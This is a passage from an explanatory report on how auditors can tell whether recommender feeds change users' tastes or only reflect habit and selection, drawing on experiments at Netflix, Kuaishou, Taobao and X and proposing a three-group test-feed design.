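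Participants also vary widely around the average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. They acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish addictive design features from merely engaging ones, and ask for access to platforms' data.

The experiment did not vary the design of any app, so the 31% cannot be read as the share of use that platforms engineered. Messages from friends or a web browser can also tempt people. The participants had also chosen to join a study during the first months of the pandemic, when 88% of them said they were using their phones more than before.

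### The feeds could change too

Every five seconds, the tracking app recorded which app was on the screen, but not what that app showed. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all select content for each user, and their systems kept learning throughout the study. Random assignment shows that the payments caused the lasting reduction, but the reduction may have come partly from changes in what the apps showed rather than entirely from changes in the users.

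Suppose a woman in the paid group halves her time on Instagram for three weeks. The system has fewer recent clicks to learn from, so its information about her interests becomes outdated. When the payments end, she uses the app less because the feed is less interesting, but the researchers' model counts the drop as habit. The app could also respond to her absence with notifications and its most popular videos. These may bring her back sooner, and the estimate would then understate how much her own habit had weakened.

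Friends add another feedback loop, since people who post less get fewer replies. Allcott and colleagues list connections that decay through neglect, and learning followed by forgetting, among the possible reasons for the persistence. Their ρ therefore describes a person together with her apps and contacts. It is often the right quantity for predicting how long a change in use will last on a live platform, but it can't show whether her taste changed, because it could have the same value if her taste had stayed the same.

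### How much drift to expect

| Setting | Size of the carry-over | How long it lasts | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, household records | Ten points of extra growth lead to 1 more in the next period | One or two periods | Errors in records may hide stronger habits |
| Spending, national totals | Ten points of extra growth lead to 6 more | Several periods | Adding people up makes totals smoother |
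| Brands after moving state | 40% of the gap remains at first | Half of that remains after 20 years | Trust or knowledge carried from home |
| Food after migration in India | 5.3% fewer calories in poor households | Two generations | Cooking skills |
| New routes after a London strike | About 5% of disrupted commuters kept one | Beyond the strike | Learning about better routes |
| Consecutive programmes in Italy | 10% more demand for one adds 2–4% to the next | Within an evening | The effort of switching channel |
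| Phone apps after payments end | 34% of the reduction, then 21% | Halves about every five weeks | Changes in feeds and in contact with friends |

These studies show no single rate of habit formation. The effects last from an evening to two generations, and the slowest come from experience built up over years. An auditor should use the row that most resembles the behaviour in question as a rough guide.

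The phone experiment can be applied, with caution, to the viewer whose celebrity viewing rose from 12 videos a day to 26. Suppose the platform began to promote the category to everyone, and this immediately raised her viewing to 20. If celebrity videos followed the same ρ and λ as total time on apps, habit would raise the increase from 8 videos a day in the first three weeks to 10.8 in the next three, then 12.5, then 13.7. She would be watching about 26 a day by weeks ten to twelve. Promotion and ordinary habit formation would therefore account for the whole rise, even if no system had selected videos for their effect on her taste.

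Speed is also a poor test of whether a system engineered a change in preferences. A promotion can change consumption overnight, and a new user's habit stock grows fastest in her first weeks. A slow or modest drift doesn't rule out engineering either, because a system that gains a little from each small change in taste could shift preferences no faster than habit does.

A drift well beyond the benchmark justifies a closer look. About a quarter of the extra usage from Luo and colleagues' bedtime campaign remained eight weeks later. The phone estimates imply that only about 14% of a three-week shock would remain by then, and a one-week campaign should leave even less. Something besides the habit in the phone study was probably at work, or late-night viewing is more habit-forming than phone use in general. If Luo and colleagues are right that the campaign mainly revealed unmet demand, an auditor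 who treated the excess as proof of engineering would wrongly blame the system for changing users' tastes.

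## Separating the feed's response from the user's in viewing records

Methods built for checkout data assume that one household's purchases don't change what the shop offers. A feed changes what it offers after almost every choice, so an analyst who leaves that change out of the model will count its effects as habit.

Suppose a user watches yₜ celebrity videos on day t, out of eₜ that the feed shows her:

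yₜ = h·yₜ₋₁ + b·eₜ + other influences

eₜ = r·yₜ₋₁ + other influences

The analyst wants h, the direct effect of yesterday's viewing on today's. For each celebrity video she watched yesterday, the feed shows r more today, and each extra video shown leads her to watch b more. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

yₜ = (h + br)·yₜ₋₁ + other influences

A linear estimate that omits exposure therefore returns h + br. If h is 0.1, r is 1.5 and b is 0.3, the analyst reports a habit effect of 0.55, more than five times the true value.

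Controlling for lasting tastes does not remove the excess, because the feed responds to what she watched yesterday, whatever her reasons. Randomising the past choice doesn't remove it either. If an experiment led a random half of users to watch one extra celebrity video yesterday, the feed would respond to that video too, and the estimate would still be 0.55. This figure, like the persistence in the phone experiment, can be used to predict viewing on a live platform but not to tell whether her taste has changed.

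The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Many feeds avoid showing the same item twice, so r may be negative for a single video even when it is positive for the category. A user who would rewatch a favourite sketch may never be shown it again, and her record will then understate her habit.

Adding exposure to the equation only partly solves the problem. Suppose two users each receive 20 celebrity videos today, but yesterday the first watched many and the second watched none. The second user must have done something else that led the system to recommend the videos, such as searching for a singer. The interest behind that search also makes her more likely to watch, so comparing the two users understates habit. The analyst has to record these other signals or find exposure that the system assigned at random.

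Computer scientists call this problem *algorithmic confounding*. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. When retrained after every round, all four recommenders that learned from behaviour made users' viewing more alike than ideal recommendations would have. When they were trained only once, the effect was mild and soon faded. Viewing that converges or narrows is therefore poor evidence that tastes are changing, although the simulation assumed fixed tastes and so cannot show that real ones stay fixed.

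*The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) uses two models, one for how people come across films and one for how much they like them. It estimates the first from records of which films each person watched. An auditor with a platform's own logs can estimate it better, because the logs record what the platform showed each person.

### What the logs have to contain

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
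|---|---|
| Every item shown, including those the user skipped | A missing play could mean dislike or lack of opportunity |
| Position, time and type of screen | A move up the screen looks like a stronger taste |
| Each item's score and the inputs behind it | Interest that the system had already detected looks like an effect of the recommendation |
| Version of the system, and any experiments the user was in | An analyst applies one version's rules to another version's feed |
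| High-scoring items that the system did not show | Nobody can tell what she would have seen instead |
| Items placed at random, and the probability of each placement | No comparison is free of targeting |

*Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) makes the point about missing plays and adds that items a user saw and ignored may still interest her. The type of screen determines what counts as a play. On the video app Kuaishou, one screen offers thumbnails to click and another plays videos automatically, so a user's conversion rate could change simply because she switched screens.

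An analyst who has a record of every recommendation can still be misled by leaving out inputs the feed used to score videos. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, point out that engineers routinely discard some of these inputs, which creates hidden causes that the platform could avoid because it knows everything that led to a recommendation. Suppose a feed selects videos by age group and later starts using search history as well. An analyst who still controls only for age will find that celebrity videos get more plays, partly because the feed now sends them to people who have searched for celebrities. In Merkov and colleagues' simulation, a system trained on such data made worse recommendations the next day. It recovered once its training data came from a feed that no longer used the extra input. When two versions in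 an experiment shared their training data, the error lasted as long as the experiment.

Complete logs of what a recommender considered take a lot of storage. *RecFlow* (2024), a public dataset from a commercial platform, contains 38 million interactions by 42,000 users over 37 days, plus 1.9 billion records from six stages of selection, including items never shown to users. The video feed on the shopping platform Taobao scores hundreds of candidates for each request. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, say that keeping them all is infeasible, so they store the 200 with the highest scores. An auditor who wants to know what else a user might have seen therefore has to request the candidate records before they are discarded.

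Random placement is the most valuable entry in the table because the video a user sees doesn't depend on the system's predictions about her. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kuaishou did this for two weeks without telling users. Each time the system produced a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one with a video chosen at random from a pool of 7,583. The resulting dataset contains about 1.19 million random placements among 27,285 users.

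Gao and colleagues' data include only about 43 random placements per user. If 2% of those were celebrity videos, the average user would have received fewer than one, so the data can show how a group's response to a category changes but not how one person's does. The researchers also started with more than 200,000 users and kept only those with at least ten random placements, who are probably heavier users than most. They withhold the probability of replacement as a commercial secret, though an outside auditor would want it.

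### Splitting plays into recommendations and conversion

With exposure on file, the analyst can break a change in viewing into two parts:

plays = recommended items × conversion rate

In an invented example, the feed doubles the number of celebrity videos it shows a user in every 100 slots.

| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity videos recommended | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Conversion rate | 30% | 33% | 1.1 |
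| Celebrity videos played | 3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum. The natural logarithm of 2.2 is 0.788. Doubling the recommendations contributes 0.693 of that, or 88%, and the higher conversion rate contributes the other 12%. With ordinary subtraction, some of the increase depends on both changes and can't be assigned to either alone. Of the 3.6 extra plays, 3 come from showing ten more videos at the old conversion rate, 0.3 from the higher rate on the original ten, and 0.3 from the higher rate on the ten new videos.

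Counting per 100 slots matters because a user who stays longer sees more of everything. If she doubled her time on the app and the feed kept the same mix, her celebrity recommendations would double. A split based on raw counts would attribute that increase to the feed, when it came from her decision to keep swiping.

The 88% is also only an accounting result and doesn't show what started the change. She may first have grown fonder of celebrity videos and watched five of her ten, after which the system began to show her twenty. As the feed reached less suitable videos, her conversion rate could have fallen back to 33%. The final figures would be the same, and most of the rise would be attributed to the feed even though a change in her taste had started it. Daily records help because they show whether the conversion rate or the number of recommendations changed first.

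The conversion rate can also change when the user's taste doesn't. Suppose she plays 60% of the videos with singers and 10% of those with actors. If 40% of the celebrity videos in her feed feature singers and the rest feature actors, her conversion rate for the category is 30%. If the system learns to show her more singers and their share rises to 46%, the rate rises to 33%, although her taste for each kind of video hasn't changed. Finer categories reduce this problem but can't eliminate it, because a system can always get better at choosing between two singers.

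A Netflix experiment shows that better selection alone can raise engagement. For 60 days in 2025, Netflix kept some of about 8.6 million subscribers on a frozen version of its recommender while the rest received every improvement. According to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, the improvements increased both total plays and the share of plays that came from recommendations. The paper's model explains these results without any change in taste. An auditor who saw only the increases could easily have concluded that Netflix had made users like its films more.

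One way to avoid this problem is to calculate conversion only for randomly placed videos, which the system has not matched to the user. If she plays more of these than similar users with a different feed history, better matching cannot be the reason. Showing all of these users the same test feed extends the comparison to every video they see.

Some engineers instead build a model that divides each click into habit and interest, as Zhang, Li and Xu (2026) do in *OrDA* for the home page of Zhima, a Chinese app. One part of their model predicts clicks from the user's characteristics alone, and they call its output habit. Another part also uses the content, and they call its output interest. Training forces the two to be unrelated. Ranking by the interest part increased click-through by 5.64%, so the division is useful to the firm. But anything that makes a person click more on all content counts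 as habit, including a lasting fondness for browsing that no past click caused. The labels come from the model's design, and a higher click rate does not show that they are accurate.

### The bedtime campaign in detail

Luo and colleagues applied the split to their experiment with celebrity sleep reminders. Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded the reminders, which generally lasted less than 30 seconds. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, and each treated user received at most one boosted video. The researchers followed a random sample of 200,000 users who had been active on the first day, half of whom were treated.

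About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it.

| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | One week later | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

Luo and colleagues' main result is a 14.75% late-night increase in the campaign week, calculated from daily instead of weekly records. Treated users who never opened the app at night behaved like their counterparts in the control group, as expected, because the boost could not reach them.

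If the campaign affected only the people who saw a reminder because of the boost, their late-night use rose by about 93%. A typical user sees about 3,200 videos in eight days, and the platform had deliberately added one. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender amplified its effect. In their account, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it rarely showed them celebrities and collected too little evidence to correct the estimate. The reminder produced that evidence, and the system then changed the feed.

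Games rose from 3.92% of the feed's recommendations to about 4.07%. Anime and sports also gained share, while books and cars lost it. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain most. Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign must have caused these shifts. It is still unclear whether the shifts caused the extra viewing or resulted from it.

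The main rival explanation Luo and colleagues consider is that the reminders acted as advertising and made people want more celebrity content. If so, they reason, conversion should have risen most in categories close to celebrity entertainment. Instead, it rose in almost all of the 38 categories, with no clear relationship to how close each was (p = 0.23). They conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within categories.

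This result counts against a strong advertising effect, but it is imprecise. The reported slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to about half the slope Luo and colleagues found for recommendations, so a moderate advertising effect is still possible. The test also assumes that a change in users' wants would appear in conversion and not in the feed. If the reminders made users keener on games, users would have watched more games, and the system would have recommended more in response. The rise in recommendations that Luo and colleagues treat as the system's learning would then have started with a change in what users wanted.

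Their published averages allow a rough three-way split of the extra celebrity plays, which separates longer use from a change in the mix.

| Source of the extra celebrity plays | Campaign week (+5.7% plays) | Next eight weeks (+3.3% plays) |
|---|---|---|
| More videos of every kind shown | 44% | 51% |
| Larger share of celebrity videos among them | 42% | 14% |
| Higher conversion rate | 14% | 35% |

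The bottom row depends on the averaging method. Conversion rose by 0.8% and then 1.1% when calculated from these totals, but by 1.2% and then 0.8% in the researchers' figures, which average each user's daily rates. With either method, the change in the mix explains little of the extra celebrity viewing after the campaign. About half of the extra viewing came from people seeing more videos overall, which could result from better recommendations, a new habit or a stronger attachment to the app.

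The shifts between categories also look small beside the change in behaviour. Even if they were confined to the 16% of users who saw a reminder because of the boost, games would have risen from about 4% to 5% of those users' recommendations. That increase could hardly double their late-night viewing. Luo and colleagues' explanation therefore relies mostly on better matching within categories, which they infer from the conversion rates and do not observe directly.

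They dismiss habit in one sentence, arguing that it would repeat existing viewing patterns and would not reshape the feed across 38 categories. But users could have started a new habit in the campaign week, that of opening the app at 2 a.m. The system scores videos partly by time of day. If it tends to show more games and fewer books at night, a shift towards late viewing would by itself change the mix in the direction they found. Comparing the two groups' recommendations at the same hour would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

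Two further tests add little evidence. Luo and colleagues found no change in live-stream viewing, which they take as evidence against a stronger attachment to the platform. This is reasonable evidence against attachment to the app as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a habit of watching short videos, which users can form without caring for live streams. The researchers also grouped users by how much celebrity content each had received before the campaign. Celebrity recommendations rose most, in relative terms, for users who had received a moderate amount, where the researchers expected the system to have the most to learn, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

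The control group may have been affected too, because treated users' behaviour feeds into a model that serves everyone. The researchers think this makes their estimates too low, but the error is probably small because only a tenth of users were treated.

Results from Taobao suggest that forced exploration does not usually uncover hidden demand. When Fan and colleagues added random videos from categories that users had not seen for at least 15 days, neither the number of new categories reaching users nor total viewing changed significantly. Taobao's system already overestimated clicks on unfamiliar categories by about 15%, compared with 4% for familiar ones, whereas Luo and colleagues' account requires a system that underestimates users' interest. The two studies can both be right, because an average can hide users whose interest the system underestimates, and results for random videos may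 not apply to famous actors. But the Taobao result makes it harder to assume that extra viewing after a boost reveals a taste people already had.

Randomly placed videos could have helped to distinguish a change in the users from better matching by the feed. If treated users also played more of the random videos than the control group did, something about the users had changed. Otherwise, better matching would be the likelier explanation.

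### Using random variation at Netflix

Zielnicki and colleagues had no single campaign to study, so they used the small variations in what Netflix shows to similar people. Their data cover about 7,000 titles over 35 days in early 2025. On each day, a user in their model chooses one title or nothing, and the appeal of a title has three parts:

appeal = match between the title and her current preferences + bonus for being recommended + random shock

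The bonus depends on the title and its placement, with separate values for the large banner at the top of the home page, the top 25 recommendations and the top 100. A neural network calculates the user's current preferences from everything she has watched, weighting some titles more than others.

To estimate the bonus, the researchers compare users who look alike to the recommender but received different recommendations. They attribute the differences in recommendations to the random exploration that Netflix uses to gather information. The comparison works only if the model accounts for everything that influenced the recommendation. Otherwise, it has the problem that Merkov and colleagues describe.

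Zielnicki and colleagues therefore checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so in eight randomly assigned groups of about a million users each. The researchers measured where the lost plays went. If dramas lose 100 plays when they become less prominent and 30 of those go to comedies, the *diversion ratio* from dramas to comedies is 30%. The model's predicted ratios correlated with the experimental ones at 0.86 and explained 73% of their variation. Estimating the recommendation bonuses from randomised data also gave similar values. This is good evidence that the model captures how recommendations redirect viewing over a few weeks.

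The table shows the split into selection, targeting and exposure for an invented title, using figures that match the average proportions in the study.

| Plays per 10,000 users | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 10 | 30 |
| Users to whom Netflix recommends it | 161 | 304 |

The naive comparison, 304 plays against 10, gives a gap of 294. Of these, 151 (51.3%) come from *selection*, because the users Netflix picks are already more likely to watch. Another 20 (6.8%) come from *exposure*, the effect of a recommendation on average users, and the other 123 (41.9%) come from *targeting*, the extra effect on the users Netflix picks. For those users, the recommendation itself adds 143 plays, about seven times its effect on average users.

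The size of the targeting share depends partly on the model's form. The model adds the same bonus to a recommended title for every user, so users respond differently to a recommendation only because they value the title and its alternatives differently. The model cannot represent differences in how much people trust recommendations. The researchers' simulations of other feeds have the same limitation. In these simulations, random recommendations reduce engagement by 16%, and recommending the most popular titles to everyone reduces it by 12%. The researchers think the true losses would be larger, because users would come to trust a worse feed less.

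The model separates the effect of today's recommendation from the preferences a user brings to it, but does not explain where those preferences came from. Zielnicki and colleagues cite Heckman's distinction between state dependence and heterogeneity, but say they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating the two. If a user has watched five thrillers, the network predicts that she will like a sixth, whether she acquired the taste by watching them or already had it.

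This affects how an auditor should read the 51.3%. Suppose months of thriller recommendations have made a user fond of thrillers. Her readiness to watch the next one without a recommendation now counts as selection, as if she had liked thrillers before the recommender suggested any. To detect the recommender's earlier influence, the auditor would have to compare her with similar users who had received a different feed during those months.

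## Designing an experiment that measures taste on a common test feed

Researchers can measure how a feed has changed tastes by giving groups different feeds and then a common test feed. Google's search advertising team developed a similar method, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), to measure how the adverts people see affect their willingness to click on later ones. The team gave randomly chosen groups different adverts, usually for about three months, and then treated the groups alike. Any difference that remained in this *post-period* came from the earlier adverts' effect on users.

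A recommender needs a stricter version, because the live policy would pick different videos for people with different histories. An experiment on the viewer's app could run as follows.

1. Show the test feed to a separate random sample of users, and adjust its mix until they pick celebrity videos 10% of the time, the category's share of viewing at the start.
2. Randomly assign other users to three groups, and check that their past viewing is similar. The live group keeps the current policy and all its updates. The frozen group gets a copy of the policy and of each user's history as they stood on the first day, but new videos can still enter the feed. The random group gets videos drawn at random from the catalogue.
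3. Run the three feeds for twelve weeks.
4. Show every group the same test feed. It might consist of several screens, each offering ten unfamiliar videos from ten categories in shuffled order, without autoplay.
5. Move everyone to one policy, reset their histories to the first day, and repeat the test some weeks later to see how much of any difference remains.

The frozen group needs new videos because it would otherwise run out of things to watch. A new video has no clicks yet, so the frozen model has to score it by its topic, creator and similar features. If engineers supplied the live group's clicks instead, the frozen feed would start adapting again.

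The experiment has to run for months because tastes may take that long to settle. In Google's studies, people's willingness to click on adverts moved gradually to a new level. Researchers can track such a change by giving the test feed to a different small part of each group every week. Hohnhold and colleagues similarly showed the new adverts to a fresh random sample each day and compared these people with others who had seen the adverts for weeks.

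Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, suggest staggering the dates on which people start and stop using an algorithm. Their main example is software that advises doctors. Comparing doctors who have just lost the software with doctors who never had it shows how using it affected their own judgement. On a feed, staggered dates would show how many weeks of exposure it takes to change a taste, but would leave fewer people for the main comparison. The design also assumes that the algorithm stays fixed, which is true of the frozen feed but not of the live one.

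### Splitting the 12 points

Suppose celebrity videos rise from 10% to 22% of viewing in the live group. On the test feed, the live group picks them 16% of the time, the frozen group 13% and the random group 11%. Subtracting each percentage from the next higher one divides the 12-point rise into parts of 6, 3, 2 and 1 points.

| Subtraction | Points | Source | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
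| 22 − 16 | 6 | Supply: the live feed now offers more celebrity videos, or better ones | Users choose from the test feed as they would have chosen from the week-one feed |
| 16 − 13 | 3 | The feed's adaptation since the first day | The same kinds of people in both groups take the test |
| 13 − 11 | 2 | Repeated use of a fixed personal feed | As above, and boredom with the random feed has not altered how people choose |
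| 11 − 10 | 1 | General drift | The tests in week one and week twelve are equally favourable to celebrity videos |

The 3-point and 2-point differences are the most reliable figures because each comes from comparing randomly assigned groups at the same time. The 3-point difference reflects everything the live feed did that its frozen copy did not, including learning from each user's clicks and any staff decision to promote celebrities to everyone after the first day. It also includes the effect of any extra viewing time the live feed caused.

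Before the experiment began, training may already have produced a policy that builds a taste for celebrities, and the frozen copy would go on doing so. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute only the 3 points to the system and the 2 points to ordinary habit. The system-caused taste change is 3 points against the frozen baseline and 5 against the random one. Neither figure shows why the firm has this policy. Finding that out would take a fourth group with a different training objective.

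The 6 points depend on how well the researchers matched the test feed to the original one and on the tastes of the people who get the new supply. Suppose some frozen-group users spend a day on feeds built for similar live-group users, and celebrity videos make up 18% of what they watch, 5 points more than they pick on the test feed. The new supply therefore adds 5 points for people with the frozen group's tastes and 6 for people with the live group's, because people who like celebrity videos more play more of the extra ones.

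The last point compares two dates, so random assignment does not rule out other explanations for it. The difference may reflect news, repetition, or better test videos in week twelve than in week one. Researchers can check whether the videos were better by showing both sets to the same sample of people outside the experiment.

### How many users it takes

Even if two groups had identical tastes, chance would make their test results differ slightly. The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is:

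n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of users who pick a celebrity video and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level, which is a 5% chance of detecting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p at 13% and d at one percentage point, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.1131 / 0.0001, or about 17,700 users who each make one test choice. A three-point difference needs about a ninth as many, because d is squared.

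Letting each user choose several times reduces the number of users needed, but researchers learn less from ten choices by one person than from one choice by each of ten people, because a fan of celebrities will pick them repeatedly. The correlation c between one person's choices measures this repetition. It is 0 if everyone has the same taste and 1 if each person always makes the same choice. Among the earlier 1,000 users, half of them fans of A, it is 0.36. If n users are needed with one choice each, then n × (1 + (m − 1)c)/m are needed with m choices each.

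| Test choices per user | Users per group, correlation 0.05 | Users per group, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,700 | 17,700 |
| 5 | 4,300 | 6,400 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 1,700 | 4,300 |
| 50 | 1,200 | 3,800 |

When the correlation between one person's choices is 0.2, there is little reason to collect more than ten choices per person. An analyst who treated those choices as coming from ten different people would understate the margin of error by a factor of 1.67 and could easily mistake chance for a real difference. Testing many categories creates a similar risk. With the 38 categories on Luo and colleagues' platform, about two would pass the 5% threshold by chance, so the auditor should name the category in advance.

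The repeat test may need the most people. If the 3-point gap halved every five weeks, as the payments' effect did in the phone experiment, it would be 0.75 points after ten weeks. Detecting a gap that small would take about 31,500 users making one choice each.

A large platform could reach these numbers, and the Netflix experiment that Zielnicki and colleagues report was far larger, but outsiders would find it harder. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments without X's help, paying people to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. The smaller experiment ended with about 600 people in each group. If each person made one test choice, a study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 5.4 percentage points or more from a base of 13%.

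An outsider also can't force people to keep to their assigned feed. About 85% of the participants on X said they kept to theirs always or most of the time. If 15% of one group used the other group's feed, a 3-point gap would shrink to 2.55 points, and the study would need 38% more people to detect the smaller gap.

### A test that changes its takers

A user who has spent twelve weeks on a random feed may discover on the test feed that she enjoys celebrity interviews. Her later choices would then reflect the test as well as the twelve weeks. To detect this, researchers can give an early test to a random half of each group and a later test to everyone. If the halves choose differently in the later test, the early test affected those choices. A gap between groups that narrows from the first screen of a test to the last is another sign that the test is affecting choices.

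Novelty can cause a similar problem. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) explains that the measured effect of a change can grow or shrink as users get used to it. Someone coming from a random feed may love the same ten well-made videos that disappoint someone coming from a personalized one. Spreading the test over several days would show whether the gap between groups settles.

The recommender may learn from the test too, as Luo and colleagues think happened in the bedtime campaign. Engineers should therefore keep responses to the test feed out of the training data, at least until the repeat test is over.

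### Unhappy users leave

People who dislike their assigned feed may stop using the app. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced the personalised feed with random posts for about two million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Among the active Hindi-language users she analysed, time on the platform fell by 35% over a month. Those who had previously seen the most hateful content were more likely to leave.

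Departures like these could create the whole 2-point gap between the frozen and random groups. Suppose a tenth of the random group quits, and those users would have picked celebrity videos 30% of the time. The remaining users pick them 11% of the time, but the full group would have picked them 12.9% of the time, close to the frozen group's 13%.

The best remedy is to invite everyone to take the test, including people who have left, and to pay them for it. If attendance still differs, researchers can calculate *Lee bounds*, the smallest and largest effects consistent with that difference. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 users in the frozen group take the test, but only 900 in the random group. Researchers even the numbers by removing 50 people from the frozen group, and they calculate the result twice, first removing only people who picked a celebrity video and then only people who did not. The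 share of the frozen group that picked a celebrity video becomes 8.2% in the first case and 13.7% in the second, so the difference from the random group is between −2.8 and +2.7 points. This assumes that everyone who stays with a random feed would also have stayed with a frozen one.

Kalra and Gauthier et al. both report Lee bounds, and their results held up. On X, 22.7% of the participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. In a test with one choice per user, even that small gap would make the bounds 2.3 points wide, so establishing a 2-point difference would require a smaller gap in dropout rates.

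Researchers can also lose track of participants who are still using the service. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* lists unstable browser cookies among the problems of long studies, since someone who deletes her cookies may look like a new user and be assigned to another group. Assigning groups by account instead of by browser helps, though some people have several accounts.

### Groups that share a model

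Most platforms train one model on everybody's clicks, so one group's behaviour can change another group's feed. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of this in an experiment that promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher where viewing had overlapped more with viewing in the countries with it. Data from the countries with the promotion had probably changed recommendations in the others.

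Brennan and colleagues compare three remedies. Engineers can train each group's model only on that group's data, assign clusters of similar users to the same group, or divide the videos as well as the users between the groups. All three have drawbacks. For example, a model trained on less data makes worse recommendations, and the loss may be greater in one group than in another. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping all the data but weighting each record. According to Brennan and colleagues, this requires estimates of how likely each policy was to recommend each item, which may be hard to obtain.

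The three-group experiment makes it easier to keep the groups from affecting each other, because the frozen and random feeds don't learn from clicks. Engineers have to keep those two groups' clicks out of the live model's training, which removes little data when the groups contain some thousands of people on a platform with millions. They also have to remove running totals such as view counts from the frozen policy's inputs, or a video that becomes popular with everyone else will rise in the frozen feed too. If the groups still affect each other, the live group's results should change when researchers enlarge the other two.

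*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a related problem that arises when a small group gets a new model while most users stay on the old one. The live group avoids this problem because it uses the same system as most users. But an experiment on a small share of users cannot show how creators would respond if the platform froze or randomised the feed for everyone, because all three groups choose from a catalogue that the live policy has helped to shape.

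### Users who train their feeds

Some people click with their future feed in mind. A user might skip a celebrity video she would enjoy because she doesn't want twenty more tomorrow. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this with a music player they built. All 657 people they analysed heard randomly chosen songs, whatever they did. Half expected personal recommendations at the end. In a five-minute session, this half gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

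The researchers also varied what they told people about the algorithm. Participants who believed it gave most weight to likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who believed it gave most weight to listening time rated 6.4. Nearly half of participants said they try to influence the recommendations they get on real platforms.

This matters for the test feed because the three groups have learned different things about how feeds respond to clicks. People in the live group have seen their clicks change what comes next, while those in the random group have seen no effect. The live group might therefore avoid celebrity videos on the test feed, or click on them more deliberately, even if both groups had the same tastes.

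Researchers can tell a random half of each group that their test choices won't affect later recommendations, which will be true if engineers keep those choices out of training. If the message changes what people pick, some were acting strategically, and the half who received it gives the better measure of taste. The message may not remove all strategic behavior, because some people won't believe it and, as Cen and colleagues point out, planning ahead on such platforms may itself have become habitual. Their experiment measured ratings and skips, so it does not show how much strategy would shift the share of celebrity videos people choose.

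### Follow lists

Past recommendations influence whom people follow, so a chronological feed is not a neutral test of taste. Gauthier and colleagues took people who had been using the chronological feed and moved some of them to the algorithmic one. In the chronological feeds of those they moved, conservative accounts' share of posts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the chronological feeds of those who had not been moved. If researchers had used these feeds to measure taste, they would have mistaken a difference in the available posts for a difference in taste.

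The test feed therefore has to ignore follow lists, subscriptions and saved searches, and the app should send no notifications about particular creators while the test runs. Researchers can check this in the log, where every video should have appeared equally often in each group. They also have to decide whether new follows can change the frozen feed during the twelve weeks. If follows can change it, the frozen feed adapts a little, and the 3 points will understate the effect of adaptation.

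### Asking users what they like

Choices on the test feed don't show whether people enjoy what they pick. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends that platforms ask users directly about their preferences, through surveys and other methods. Researchers could ask each group before and after the twelve weeks how much they like celebrity videos, and have them rate some of the test videos. If the live group picked celebrity videos more often than the other groups but liked them no better, its members might be choosing automatically or wanting the videos without enjoying them much.

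A user's ratings can also change while her tastes stay the same. After three months of excellent celebrity interviews, she may rate an average one 6 out of 10 instead of 7, but still choose it over a drama. Asking her to rank videos from several categories reduces this problem, because applying a stricter standard to all of them doesn't change their order.

A survey can't replace the random groups either, because a user may sincerely say that the app made her a celebrity fan without knowing what she would have liked after twelve weeks on another feed. Many people also don't answer surveys. When Kalra surveyed users through WhatsApp, few replied despite generous incentives, and later telephone surveys got a response rate of about 40%. If people who dislike their feed are less likely to answer, the survey will make that feed look more popular than it is.

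## What experiments on live recommenders have found

Many experiments on feeds measure people while the groups are still seeing different content. The results can show that a feed changed what people watched or shared, but seldom whether it changed what they would choose from the same options. Political opinions are a partial exception, because researchers can ask everyone the same questions. A 2023 experiment on X did this and found that turning on the platform's algorithm changed some opinions, but turning it off did not change them back.

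### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American X users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned them to one of X's two feeds for seven weeks. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The final survey had 4,965 respondents. The study measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the roughly 1,200 who had started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,760 or so.

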